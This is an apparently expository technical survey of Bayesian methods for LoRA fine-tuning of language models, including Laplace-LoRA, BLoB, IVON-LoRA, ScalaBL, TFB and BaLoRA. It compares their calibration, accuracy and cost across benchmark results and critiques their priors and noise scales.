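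The formula assumes that θ̂ is the peak of the posterior. In these experiments it was not, because fine-tuning used no weight decay (which amounts to a flat prior) and stopped after a fixed number of steps. The formula's τ therefore belongs to a posterior that does not peak at θ̂.

Later work suggests that the evidence is a poor way to choose τ when data are scarce. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates τ before fine-tuning from the pretrained model's mistakes. If a single change to the weights would correct many of these mistakes, they should be correlated across similar examples, and the strength of the correlation indicates how large a change to expect. The calculation took at most 40 seconds. On four text-classification tasks with RoBERTa-large, an older language model, this method gave a lower NLL than the evidence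 did in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 training examples. With 64 examples, the evidence-tuned model had a worse NLL than the pretrained model. Searching for τ on held-out data gave an NLL 0.03 to 0.09 nats lower than the new method did.

### From the Gaussian to a probability

Posterior averaging with randomly drawn weights works badly with Laplace approximations. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that the Gaussian can extend into regions where the true posterior has almost no probability, and that weights drawn there can give extremely wrong predictions. They replace the network with its linear approximation around θ̂:

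f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

The Fisher curvature already treats the network as linear in its weights, so a linearized network matches the posterior. Because a linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, the logits for a question x have a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where J(x) contains the gradient of each logit with respect to the weights.

The last step turns this distribution into probabilities. Take a question with two answers, where the logit of the first is 3 higher than that of the second. The ordinary model gives the first answer 95%. Now suppose that the difference has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. One standard deviation below the mean, the difference is 1 and the probability 73%. One standard deviation above, the difference is 5 and the probability 99%. Uncertainty in the logit therefore lowers the average, because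 the probability has far more room to fall than to rise. A standard approximation for a mean μ and variance v, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, also use, is

P ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

With μ = 3 and v = 4, the square root is 1.60, the corrected logit is 1.87, and the probability is about 87%. Averaging the probability over many random draws of the logit gives almost the same figure.

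For questions with several answers, Yang and colleagues draw random logits and average the resulting probabilities. They found the multi-answer version of the formula considerably worse, probably because it ignores the covariance between logits. In the two-answer example, if each logit has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 8, the variance of their difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4, as before. Ignoring the covariance would raise this variance to 20 and lower the probability to 73%.

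For two-class networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this correction helps far from the training data. An ordinary network's logit grows without limit as the input moves away from the data in a straight line, so its confidence approaches 100%. Dividing the logit by a fixed temperature cannot prevent this. Under a Gaussian posterior, however, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to the distance, so the corrected logit levels off. This holds even if the Gaussian covers only the last layer. The confidence far from the data still depends on the width of the Gaussian, and therefore partly on τ.

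### Accuracy and calibration on six sets of questions

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of questions with a few fixed answers. Two came from Winogrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to, and two from ARC, a collection of school science questions. The others were OpenBookQA (elementary science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The baselines included the average of three checkpoints from one training run and an ensemble of three separately trained adapters. After 5,000 steps, the smallest and largest sets gave these results, with accuracy and ECE in percent:

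| Method | Winogrande small: accuracy | ECE | NLL | BoolQ: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.4 | 31.2 | 3.15 | 86.1 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67.8 | 29.4 | 2.81 | 86.0 | 4.1 | 0.35 |
| Three checkpoints | 67.4 | 29.7 | 2.58 | 86.3 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Three adapters | 68.0 | 24.7 | 2.46 | 86.8 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| Laplace, last layer | 67.4 | 22.8 | 0.98 | 86.1 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
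| Laplace, all layers | 67.3 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 86.1 | 2.1 | 0.34 |

On Winogrande small, the model with standard fine-tuning was right two times out of three, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both answers equal probability, because it assigned probabilities near 1 to its wrong answers. Applying the Laplace approximation to all adapter layers removed almost all of this overconfidence. On BoolQ, the fine-tuned model had little overconfidence to remove, and averaging three checkpoints did slightly better than Laplace.

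The low ECE on Winogrande is weak evidence that Laplace separates easy questions from hard ones. A model that gave every chosen answer 67% confidence would have an NLL of 0.63, hardly worse than Laplace's 0.60. On the larger Winogrande set, a constant confidence would have given an NLL of 0.58, better than Laplace's 0.63. Most of the gain on these two sets came from lowering confidence overall.

The size of the gain also depends on how the baseline was trained. At four questions per step, 5,000 steps amount to 31 passes through the 640 questions of Winogrande small but only two through BoolQ's 9,430. Training for 31 passes without weight decay tends to produce overconfidence, and some of it was avoidable. The paper has no separate comparison with weight decay switched on, although it calls its baseline MAP (maximum a posteriori), which suggests a regularized model. Laplace still improved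 calibration at the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, so better-timed stopping would not have removed the benefit.

The results on Mistral 7B, a stronger open model, are less uniform. Laplace had the lowest NLL on all six sets, sometimes tied with another method. However, ECE rose from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy and from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge. The model got 89.4% of the ARC-Easy questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.6 points of the 21.6% ECE. At least half of that ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, so Laplace overcorrected. On RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than Laplace on three of six tasks.

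### Temperature scaling on the same questions

For a second comparison, the team trained on 80% of each set and used the remaining 20% to fit a temperature and choose τ, so each method had one number to fit on the same data.

| Questions | ECE: plain | Temperature | Laplace | NLL: plain | Temperature | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
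| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace had lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six sets, by 0.01 to 0.05 nats, and lower ECE on five. On Winogrande small, where plain fine-tuning did worst, temperature scaling reduced NLL by 2.07 nats and Laplace reduced it by 2.09. OpenBookQA was the only set where Laplace reduced NLL by more than twice as much as temperature scaling did.

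Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that the two corrections also work together. With 256 or more training examples, fitting a temperature on top of their Laplace predictions brought the results within 0.01 nats of a full search for τ. With 64 examples, the held-out set had only 13, and fitting a temperature made every method worse.

### Questions unlike the training data

To see how the methods handle less familiar inputs, Yang and colleagues used the model they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. They gave it the ARC questions, which are similar, and then questions in four subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The NLLs below come from models with the temperature and τ fitted on held-out OpenBookQA questions:

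| Test questions | Plain | Temperature | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Computer science | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Engineering | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Law | 1.81 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Health | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

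Full Laplace beat temperature scaling by 0.05 nats on the familiar questions. On the unfamiliar ones, its advantage ranged from 0.05 to −0.03. It did not grow with distance from the training data, as it should have if Laplace were detecting unfamiliar questions. Full Laplace was slightly behind temperature scaling on law, the hardest subject, where 37% of answers were right. All the methods did worse on law than the 1.39 nats they would have scored by giving each of the four answers 25%. The temperature scaling results for law varied a lot between runs, so the order there is uncertain, but these results don't support the idea that Laplace is especially good on unfamiliar questions.

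Under distribution shift, Laplace with τ chosen using the evidence reduced the ECE of plain fine-tuning from 34.2% to 17.9% on health questions and from 35.2% to 24.7% on law questions. This is useful when no held-out data exist, but the error of about 25 points on law questions is still too high to trust the model's confidence.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues directly tested whether the posterior helps detect unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether a review is positive or negative, then mixed in news articles and measured how often a random article got a higher uncertainty score than a random review. The score reflects how much the predictions vary across the posterior. With their choice of τ, the articles scored higher 79% to 81% of the time, and in all 34 runs they did so more often than with τ chosen by the evidence. The posterior therefore contains information about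 unfamiliarity. They excluded the ordinary fine-tuned model because it has no posterior, so the test doesn't show whether its plain confidence would have separated the articles from the reviews just as well.

### Last layer or all layers

A Gaussian over the last layer alone takes less compute, but it was not enough when τ was chosen by maximizing the evidence, even though Kristiadi and colleagues' proof suggests it could be. On Winogrande small, last-layer Laplace left an ECE of 22.8%, compared with 2.1% for all layers. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the uncertainty in the logits came from the earlier layers. Maximizing the evidence made the last layer's Gaussian so narrow that it barely changed the predictions.

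When Yang and colleagues tuned τ on held-out data, most of the difference disappeared, and last-layer Laplace had the lower ECE on three of the six sets. Tuning had widened the last layer's Gaussian until the logits varied enough. They point out that the resulting posterior is very different from what we would expect from Bayes' rule. In that setting, last-layer Laplace works more like a flexible version of temperature scaling than like an estimate of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

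The team also tried covering only 8, 16 or 24 of the model's 32 layers. Covering more than eight usually gave a lower NLL than eight did, but 24 layers did as well as all 32 or slightly better.

The correlations between weights mattered more. When the approximation used only the diagonal of F, and τ was chosen using the evidence, accuracy fell well below plain fine-tuning on the ARC sets, and ECE was worse on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Tuning τ on held-out data reversed much of this decline. This weakly suggests that independent Gaussians, which IVON also uses, lose information that matters in language models. However, a diagonal fitted after training can behave differently from one that influenced training.

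### Cost

Fitting the Gaussian added between 1% and 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. It increased the time by 2% on Winogrande small and by 14% on OpenBookQA, but the team computed the curvature ten times during each run, and a user needs to compute it only once. The team estimates an overhead of about 1% in practice.

These measurements cover fine-tuning and fitting but not prediction, where Laplace-LoRA is more demanding. For every question, it must compute the gradient of each answer's logit with respect to all the adapter weights, which requires running backwards through the network as well as forwards. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a limit on its use where computing resources are scarce. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found serious weaknesses in both its memory use at prediction time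 and the consistency of its results. One remedy is to make the adapter smaller. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) places the Gaussian on a single small square matrix per layer. At rank 8, this matrix has 64 weights, so a table of all their pairs has only 4,096 entries.

All of these tests used questions with a short list of possible answers, so the covariance matrix of the logits was at most 4 by 4. When a language model generates free text, it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Computing a gradient for each token would be impractical, and Yang and colleagues report no experiments on free text generation.

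### Why fine-tuning and not pretraining

Yang and colleagues consider the advantages of Bayesian pretraining unclear because the datasets are huge and pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated. They also focus on fine-tuning because it needs much less computation than pretraining, which leaves more room for the overhead of a Bayesian method.

Newer measurements support the point about calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models are well calibrated when they answer directly, even those with a billion weights or fewer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1%. Chat formatting raised ECE by another 2.7%.

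But Laplace-LoRA may not address the cause of the poor calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that fine-tuning on example answers left calibration fairly good. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer, damaged it badly. The paper's explanation is that preference training does not reward accurate probabilities. Laplace-LoRA corrects for having too few examples, and its derivation assumes a loss that does reward accurate probabilities. The experiments don't show whether it would help with the chat models that most people use.

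### What stays where it is

Laplace-LoRA does not change the trained weights. This protects accuracy, and with two possible answers the approximate formula can never change which one the model gives the higher probability. But the method also keeps any errors from fine-tuning. In the mushroom example with τ = 1, the odd mushroom has a logit of 4 and a variance of 2, so the probability that it is poisonous falls from 98% to 95%. With τ = 0.1 it falls to 79%. The data justify 50%, which the corrected probability approaches only as τ approaches zero.

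Setting B, which relies on the smell and fits the data equally well, is 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the Gaussian when τ = 1, so the posterior gives it almost no probability. The parabola can also describe the loss poorly near the centre, and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this can happen where the loss curves sharply.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLoB* that the weights already learned severely limit any method applied after training. Their method instead learns the centre and width of the Gaussian together during fine-tuning.

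## Fine-tuning adapters as distributions: BLoB, IVON-LoRA and cheaper variants

BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) and IVON-LoRA learn an adapter's uncertainty from the start of fine-tuning, so the random noise they add to the weights also affects which weights training ends with. Even without posterior averaging, their mean weights are on average more accurate and less overconfident than AdamW's. Averaging improves calibration further but lowers BLoB's accuracy. Methods that need less compute come close to these results. In one experiment, a single noise level for the whole model worked as well as the two million that BLoB learns separately.

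### A Gaussian over one of the two matrices

A LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a frozen weight matrix W0. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and rank 8, the matrix A turns the inputs into eight numbers, and B turns those eight numbers into changes to the outputs. Wang and colleagues put an independent Gaussian on every entry of A and none on B. Whenever the model runs, the layer uses

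W = W0 + B(M + Ω ∘ ε)

Here M contains the means, Ω contains the standard deviations, ε contains random draws from a standard Gaussian, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Training updates M, Ω and B, but B has no noise.

LoRA starts with B at zero so that fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. With noise on B, the average over many draws would still match the pretrained model, but single draws could be far from it, and averaging out the difference would take impractically many draws. Noise on A has no effect at the start because B is zero. Adding noise only to A also halves the extra memory.

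The entries of A are independent, but they produce correlated entries in W. For example, B in a rank-1 adapter might have the value 2 for the first output and −1 for the second. If the noise raises one entry of A by 0.01, the weight from the corresponding input to the first output rises by 0.02, and the weight to the second falls by 0.01. These two weights always change in this ratio. At rank 8, the noise can move W in only 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 independent directions out of 16.8 million, and the distribution has zero variance in the rest.

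These correlations would not help in the mushroom example, because they only link weights on the same input. The uncertainty there is about how much the prediction should depend on the cap and how much on the smell, and BLoB treats weights on different inputs as independent.

The prior for each entry of A is a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation σp. For an entry with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL term is, up to a constant,

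(m² + s²)/(2σp²) − log s

This pulls the mean toward zero, and therefore the model toward its pretrained state. It also widens the Gaussian until s equals σp, unless a narrower one fits the data better.

This amounts to a prior over the full matrix W centred on the pretrained weights. An ordinary prior with some width in all 16.8 million directions would make the KL divergence infinite, because BLoB's distribution has zero width in most of them. Wang and colleagues therefore confine the prior to the directions that B allows, and prove that the divergence for W then equals the one for A, which is easy to compute. However, training changes B, so the prior over W also changes as the model learns from the data.

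Training draws noise once per step. Normally, all examples in a batch would share that draw, and its effect on the gradient would not average out. Flipout varies the noise between examples by multiplying it by random signs, one for each input dimension and one for each row of A. Because the Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, flipping its signs doesn't change its distribution. Each example needs 4,104 random signs instead of 32,768 new Gaussian numbers.

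### BLoB's accuracy and calibration

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same six sets of questions that Yang and colleagues used for Laplace-LoRA. "Mean" is BLoB without noise, and "10 samples" is posterior averaging over ten draws. All figures are percentages:

| Questions | Accuracy: plain | BLoB mean | BLoB, 10 samples | ECE: plain | Laplace | BLoB mean | BLoB, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
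| Winogrande small | 69.0 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 29.8 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 29.0 | 16.3 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.7 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 13.1 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Winogrande medium | 74.5 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 20.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.5 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| BoolQ | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Average | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

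Using the mean weights alone raised accuracy by one point and cut the ECE by a third, with no extra computation per answer. Using ten samples cut the remaining ECE by more than half but lost the gain in accuracy. Average NLL fell from 1.53 with plain fine-tuning to 0.69 with the mean weights and 0.53 with ten samples, so better mean weights account for about five sixths of the improvement in NLL.

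As with Laplace-LoRA, long training on small datasets made the baseline easy to improve on, and the comparison does not include temperature scaling.

BLoB's changes to Bayes by Backprop, the standard variational method it builds on, matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues tried Bayes by Backprop with noise on A only, it reached just 56.5% accuracy on Winogrande small, where guessing gives 50%, with a standard deviation of almost eight points between runs. BLoB adds Flipout, a changing weight on the KL term, and a formula for the standard deviations of the noise that lets them grow quickly from small starting values.

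Laplace did badly on ARC-Easy, where its ECE was far higher than plain fine-tuning's. Two other teams had the same problem when they ran Laplace as a baseline. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* reports ECE rising from 4.2% to 33.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, and the IVON-LoRA team found that it rose from 10.5% to 15.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. Laplace evidently overcorrected, as it did on Mistral 7B in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Rival teams may tune a baseline less carefully than its inventors would, but that does not explain the Mistral result. Laplace-LoRA therefore looks less dependable than Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 results suggest.

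On unfamiliar questions, BLoB was not clearly better than Laplace. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, its ECE was 9.8% on college chemistry and 18.3% on college physics, compared with 10.8% and 13.9% for Laplace. BLoB's NLL on physics was 1.46, worse than the 1.39 that uniform guessing would give.

### IVON-LoRA

IVON-LoRA replaces AdamW with IVON and leaves the rest of LoRA fine-tuning unchanged. It places Gaussian distributions over both LoRA matrices, A and B. Their widths come from the curvature estimate that IVON already maintains, so the method needs neither extra parameters nor Flipout.

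Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the six sets of questions. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
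| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

The mean weights alone produced the headline result, with accuracy 1.3 points higher and ECE 5.4 points lower than AdamW. Posterior averaging lowered ECE by another 3.2 points with almost no loss of accuracy. An earlier version, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, reported that accuracy rose by 2.8 points and ECE fell by 4.6 points on Llama 2 7B.

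IVON-LoRA was more accurate than Laplace-LoRA and BLoB but less well calibrated than either, and with ten samples its ECE was almost twice BLoB's. The abstract of the 2025 paper nonetheless describes it as outperforming both.

Most of IVON's accuracy gain over AdamW came from the two smallest datasets, Winogrande small (2.9 points) and ARC-Challenge (3.3 points). On BoolQ, the largest, IVON scored 0.7 points below AdamW. This pattern is consistent with IVON helping mainly by reducing overfitting. Cong and colleagues tuned AdamW's step size, but they used no weight decay and trained for about 62 epochs on Winogrande small.

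IVON-LoRA also depends on a very cold posterior. Cong and colleagues set λ, normally the number of training examples, to 500,000 or a million, although the datasets have only 640 to about 9,400 examples. For Winogrande small, this effectively counts every question about 780 times. The initial noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.02. With λ at 640 it would have been about 0.56, far larger than typical adapter weights at the start of training. The small noise probably explains why sampling reduces accuracy less with IVON than with BLoB, and also why it improves calibration less.

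### Pruning, and answers in free text

For the IVON results in the table, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of weights with the widest Gaussians in each adapter matrix to zero after training. They reasoned that a weight with a wide Gaussian has little effect on the training loss, so removing it should do little damage. Pruning a small share of the weights clearly improved calibration and sometimes slightly improved accuracy. Removing the same number of weights at random worked less well, so the widths help identify which weights matter.

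Pruning complicates the comparison with AdamW because AdamW's adapter was not pruned. Zeroing adapter weights moves a model back toward its pretrained state, which tends to be better calibrated, so pruning might have helped AdamW too. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, provides a cleaner test because the team used neither pruning nor posterior averaging there. DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, averaged 87.6 with AdamW and 88.1 with IVON, so better mean weights alone bring a small benefit.

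Cong and colleagues also tested free-text generation, which the experiments with Laplace-LoRA and BLoB left out. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generated 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW and 68.3% with IVON's mean weights. Drawing four models from the posterior and generating eight solutions with each gave 68.7%. Posterior sampling's advantage over AdamW grew to 3.7 points with 512 solutions from 64 sampled models, but this required pruning. On a set of short Python programming tasks, AdamW scored better on two of four measures.

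These experiments show that the posterior can supply useful variety when a model tries a problem many times. But they measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities for free text become more trustworthy.

Laplace, BLoB and IVON were about equally well calibrated when the test subjects were further from the training data. Cong and colleagues tested the models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA in five college subjects, where about 42% of answers were right. ECE was 34.2% with AdamW and about 12% with each of the three methods. A simpler Laplace approximation, which ignores correlations between weights, had the lowest ECE, 8.4%, but the highest on OpenBookQA itself, 17.1%. This is probably because it lowers confidence everywhere, which improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. A low ECE in unfamiliar subjects is therefore weak evidence that a method lowers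 confidence specifically on unfamiliar questions.

### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per layer

ScalaBL, the method that *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* introduces, leaves both A and B without noise and puts a short list of random numbers s between them:

W = W0 + B diag(s) A

A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight changes to the weight matrix, each made from one column of B and one row of A. The vector s has eight entries, each of which sets the strength of one change. ScalaBL learns A and B, along with a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of s. Its posterior therefore represents uncertainty about how strongly to apply each change, but not about the changes themselves.

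The design comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into such components and their strengths. A more general linear map from eight random numbers to all the entries of A would need a matrix eight times the size of A, defeating the purpose of LoRA. ScalaBL's developers also dropped Flipout and noticed no loss.

On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL was nearly as well calibrated as BLoB. Its advantage over plain fine-tuning shrank on Qwen2.5-32B. These are averages over the six sets of questions, with ten samples for BLoB and ScalaBL:

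| Method | 7B: accuracy | ECE | NLL | 32B: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 10.1 | 0.88 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 0.38 |
| Three adapters | 88.2 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 93.3 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| BLoB | 88.0 | 3.7 | 0.29 | 92.6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 92.4 | 4.4 | 0.27 |

On the smaller model, both variational methods cut the ECE by more than half. On the larger one, plain fine-tuning was already much better calibrated, and an ensemble of three ordinary adapters was about as well calibrated as either method and more accurate. These results give no reason to expect larger gains on larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The comparison omits Laplace because it ran out of memory on an 80 GB graphics card, even with the model compressed to 8 bits per weight.

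### Training-free Bayesianization: one noise scale for the whole model

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, TFB, that starts from a finished adapter, as Laplace does, but needs no gradients. TFB adds noise of the same size σ in every direction in which the adapter can change the full weights.

To achieve this, TFB adds less noise to the rows of A that B amplifies more. It first rewrites the product BA as an equivalent pair of matrices, where the new B has orthogonal columns with lengths d1 to d8. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ/di to row i of the new A. With σ = 0.004, a row that B multiplies by 2 gets noise of 0.002 and a row that B multiplies by 0.5 gets 0.008, so both contribute noise of 0.004 to the full weights.

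All layers share σ, so it is the only number left to find. Shi and colleagues calculate the NLL of the adapter's own answers to 500 training questions, then look for the largest σ that changes this NLL by no more than 0.3%. A binary search between 0.001 and 0.015 tries 0.008 first, then 0.0045 if 0.008 changes the NLL too much. After five steps, the average σ for every dataset was between 0.003 and 0.0065.

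The team applied TFB to ordinary adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, and also to BLoB's mean weights after discarding BLoB's own widths. The average NLLs over the six sets were:

| Mean weights from | No noise | TFB's single σ | BLoB's learned widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.55 | – |
| BLoB | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Replacing BLoB's roughly two million learned widths with a single number made no difference to the average, so on these tests the individual widths contributed little beyond an overall level of noise. The mean weights mattered more, since BLoB's means without any noise had a lower NLL than ordinary weights with TFB.

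When Shi and colleagues trained one adapter on all six datasets together, over 20,000 questions in total, TFB lowered the ECE from 4.7% to 1.1%. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.5%, and NLL improved by only 0.01. The small change in NLL suggests that TFB mostly corrected the overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling could also do. TFB's main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling either, but the later independent benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues does.

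Prediction can be slow even when fitting takes little compute. With ten samples, answering the test questions took 1,114 seconds, compared with 118 for the plain adapter. Restricting the noise to the last layer reduced this to 182 seconds, because the model can compute all earlier layers once and reuse the result. The ECE was 1.1% with and without this restriction.

### Counting the extra parameters

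For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a plain adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights. The Bayesian versions compare as follows:

| Method | Random numbers per draw | Extra parameters to train |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 32,768 | 32,768 standard deviations |
| IVON-LoRA | 65,536 | none |
| ScalaBL | 8 | 8 means and 8 standard deviations |
| TFB | 32,768 | none, but one σ to find for the whole model |

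BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters across all layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while ScalaBL adds 912. On Qwen2.5-32B, BLoB adds 5.3 million and ScalaBL adds 2,064. ScalaBL's developers conclude that only their method can scale to the largest current models.

The saving matters less than this ratio suggests. With their gradients and AdamW's running averages, BLoB's 5.3 million extra parameters take up about 85 MB, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs around 64 GB. Posterior averaging is the larger burden, since both methods require ten runs for every answer. ScalaBL's developers acknowledge that it has the same running time as BLoB.

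### BaLoRA: noise that depends on the question

In the methods above, the distribution over the weights is the same for every input. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) lets it change with the input. Each entry of A gets noise proportional to its size, and a small extra network takes the input x and outputs a factor α(x) that scales all of this noise.

BaLoRA can draw eight random numbers, one per row of A, instead of drawing noise for all 32,768 entries. Each row multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the products. If the weights have independent Gaussian noise, the sum is also Gaussian, with a variance of α(x) times the sum of the squared products, so drawing one number per row gives exactly the same distribution. Averaging over several draws is optional, and without it the adapter adds no computation to producing an answer.

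Suppose the network in the mushroom example has a weight of 2 on both cap and smell. An ordinary red mushroom has a logit of 2 + 2 = 4, and the odd one with the mild smell has 2 − 2 = 0. The variance is α(x) × (4 + 4) in both cases, since squaring removes the signs. The odd mushroom therefore gets more noise only if the extra network gives it a higher α, and nothing in the training data trains it to do so.

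This also makes it hard to call BaLoRA's distribution a weight posterior, because a posterior over weights given a dataset does not depend on the next input. BaLoRA is perhaps better described as a learned model of noise, trained with a variational objective.

BaLoRA's language results cover only accuracy. On Llama-3-8B, it averaged 84.7% across eight sets of commonsense questions, compared with 80.8% for plain LoRA. The LoRA figures match those in an earlier paper by another team, so the two runs may differ in more than the noise. With its best settings, BaLoRA averaged 86.7% and came first on six of the eight sets. HiRA, a non-Bayesian variant of LoRA, also averaged 86.7%, so a gain of this size does not require Bayesian methods.

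Coscia and colleagues measured calibration on image classifiers and found only tiny differences between BaLoRA and LoRA. On CIFAR-100, for example, their ECEs were 4.12% and 4.25%, respectively. Training with BaLoRA needed 29% more computation than full fine-tuning.

The strongest evidence for BaLoRA's uncertainty estimates comes from materials science. A model was fine-tuned to predict the band gap, an electronic property, of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. The test was whether its most uncertain predictions also had the largest errors. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.35 for BaLoRA and 0.31 for an ensemble of separately trained LoRA adapters. A single BaLoRA adapter thus did slightly better than the ensemble, but its uncertainty is still only a rough guide to its error.

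### Whether a noise scale chosen by tolerance is Bayesian

Under Bayes' rule, the prior and the data determine the width of the posterior, but in TFB the width follows from a tolerance of 0.3% that the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues argue that TFB is still a form of generalized variational inference, which uses the ordinary variational objective but lets λ take any value. They prove that for every λ, some tolerance gives the same σ.

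TFB keeps the mean weights fixed, so only σ can vary. More noise raises the loss but lowers the KL term, as long as σ stays below the width of the prior. Minimizing the KL term under a limit on the loss therefore means choosing the largest σ within that limit, which is what TFB does. Limiting the loss is equivalent to giving it some weight λ, by a standard theorem on convex optimization. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward as σ grows, which is reasonable near well-trained weights.

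One weakness is that the proof centres its prior on the weights that fine-tuning has already found, although a prior should not depend on the data. BLoB's prior is better in this respect because it is centred on the pretrained weights.

The value of λ is a bigger problem. The theorem shows that some λ corresponds to the 0.3% tolerance, but not that it is anywhere near the number of training examples, as ordinary variational inference requires. A rough calculation suggests that it is not. For small noise, the loss rises with the square of σ, and the best σ is the one at which

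λ = D / (2 × rise in loss)

where D is the number of random entries, about 2.1 million for Llama 3.1 8B. If the NLL before adding noise is 0.5, a tolerance of 0.3% allows a rise of 0.0015, and λ comes to about 700 million. The largest of the six datasets has 9,427 examples. TFB's posterior is therefore colder than the Bayesian one by a factor of tens of thousands, and a lower starting NLL would make the factor larger still.

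The method would still fail if λ were set to the true number of examples. For the 640 questions of Winogrande small, the same formula would allow the loss to rise by about 1,600 nats per question. The formula no longer holds for noise that large, but the noise would clearly destroy what the adapter had learned. Trippe and Turner found a similar problem in their small house-price network, where the KL term switched off most of the hidden units. The tolerance is meant to keep the KL term from overwhelming the data when there are millions of random weights and only hundreds of examples.

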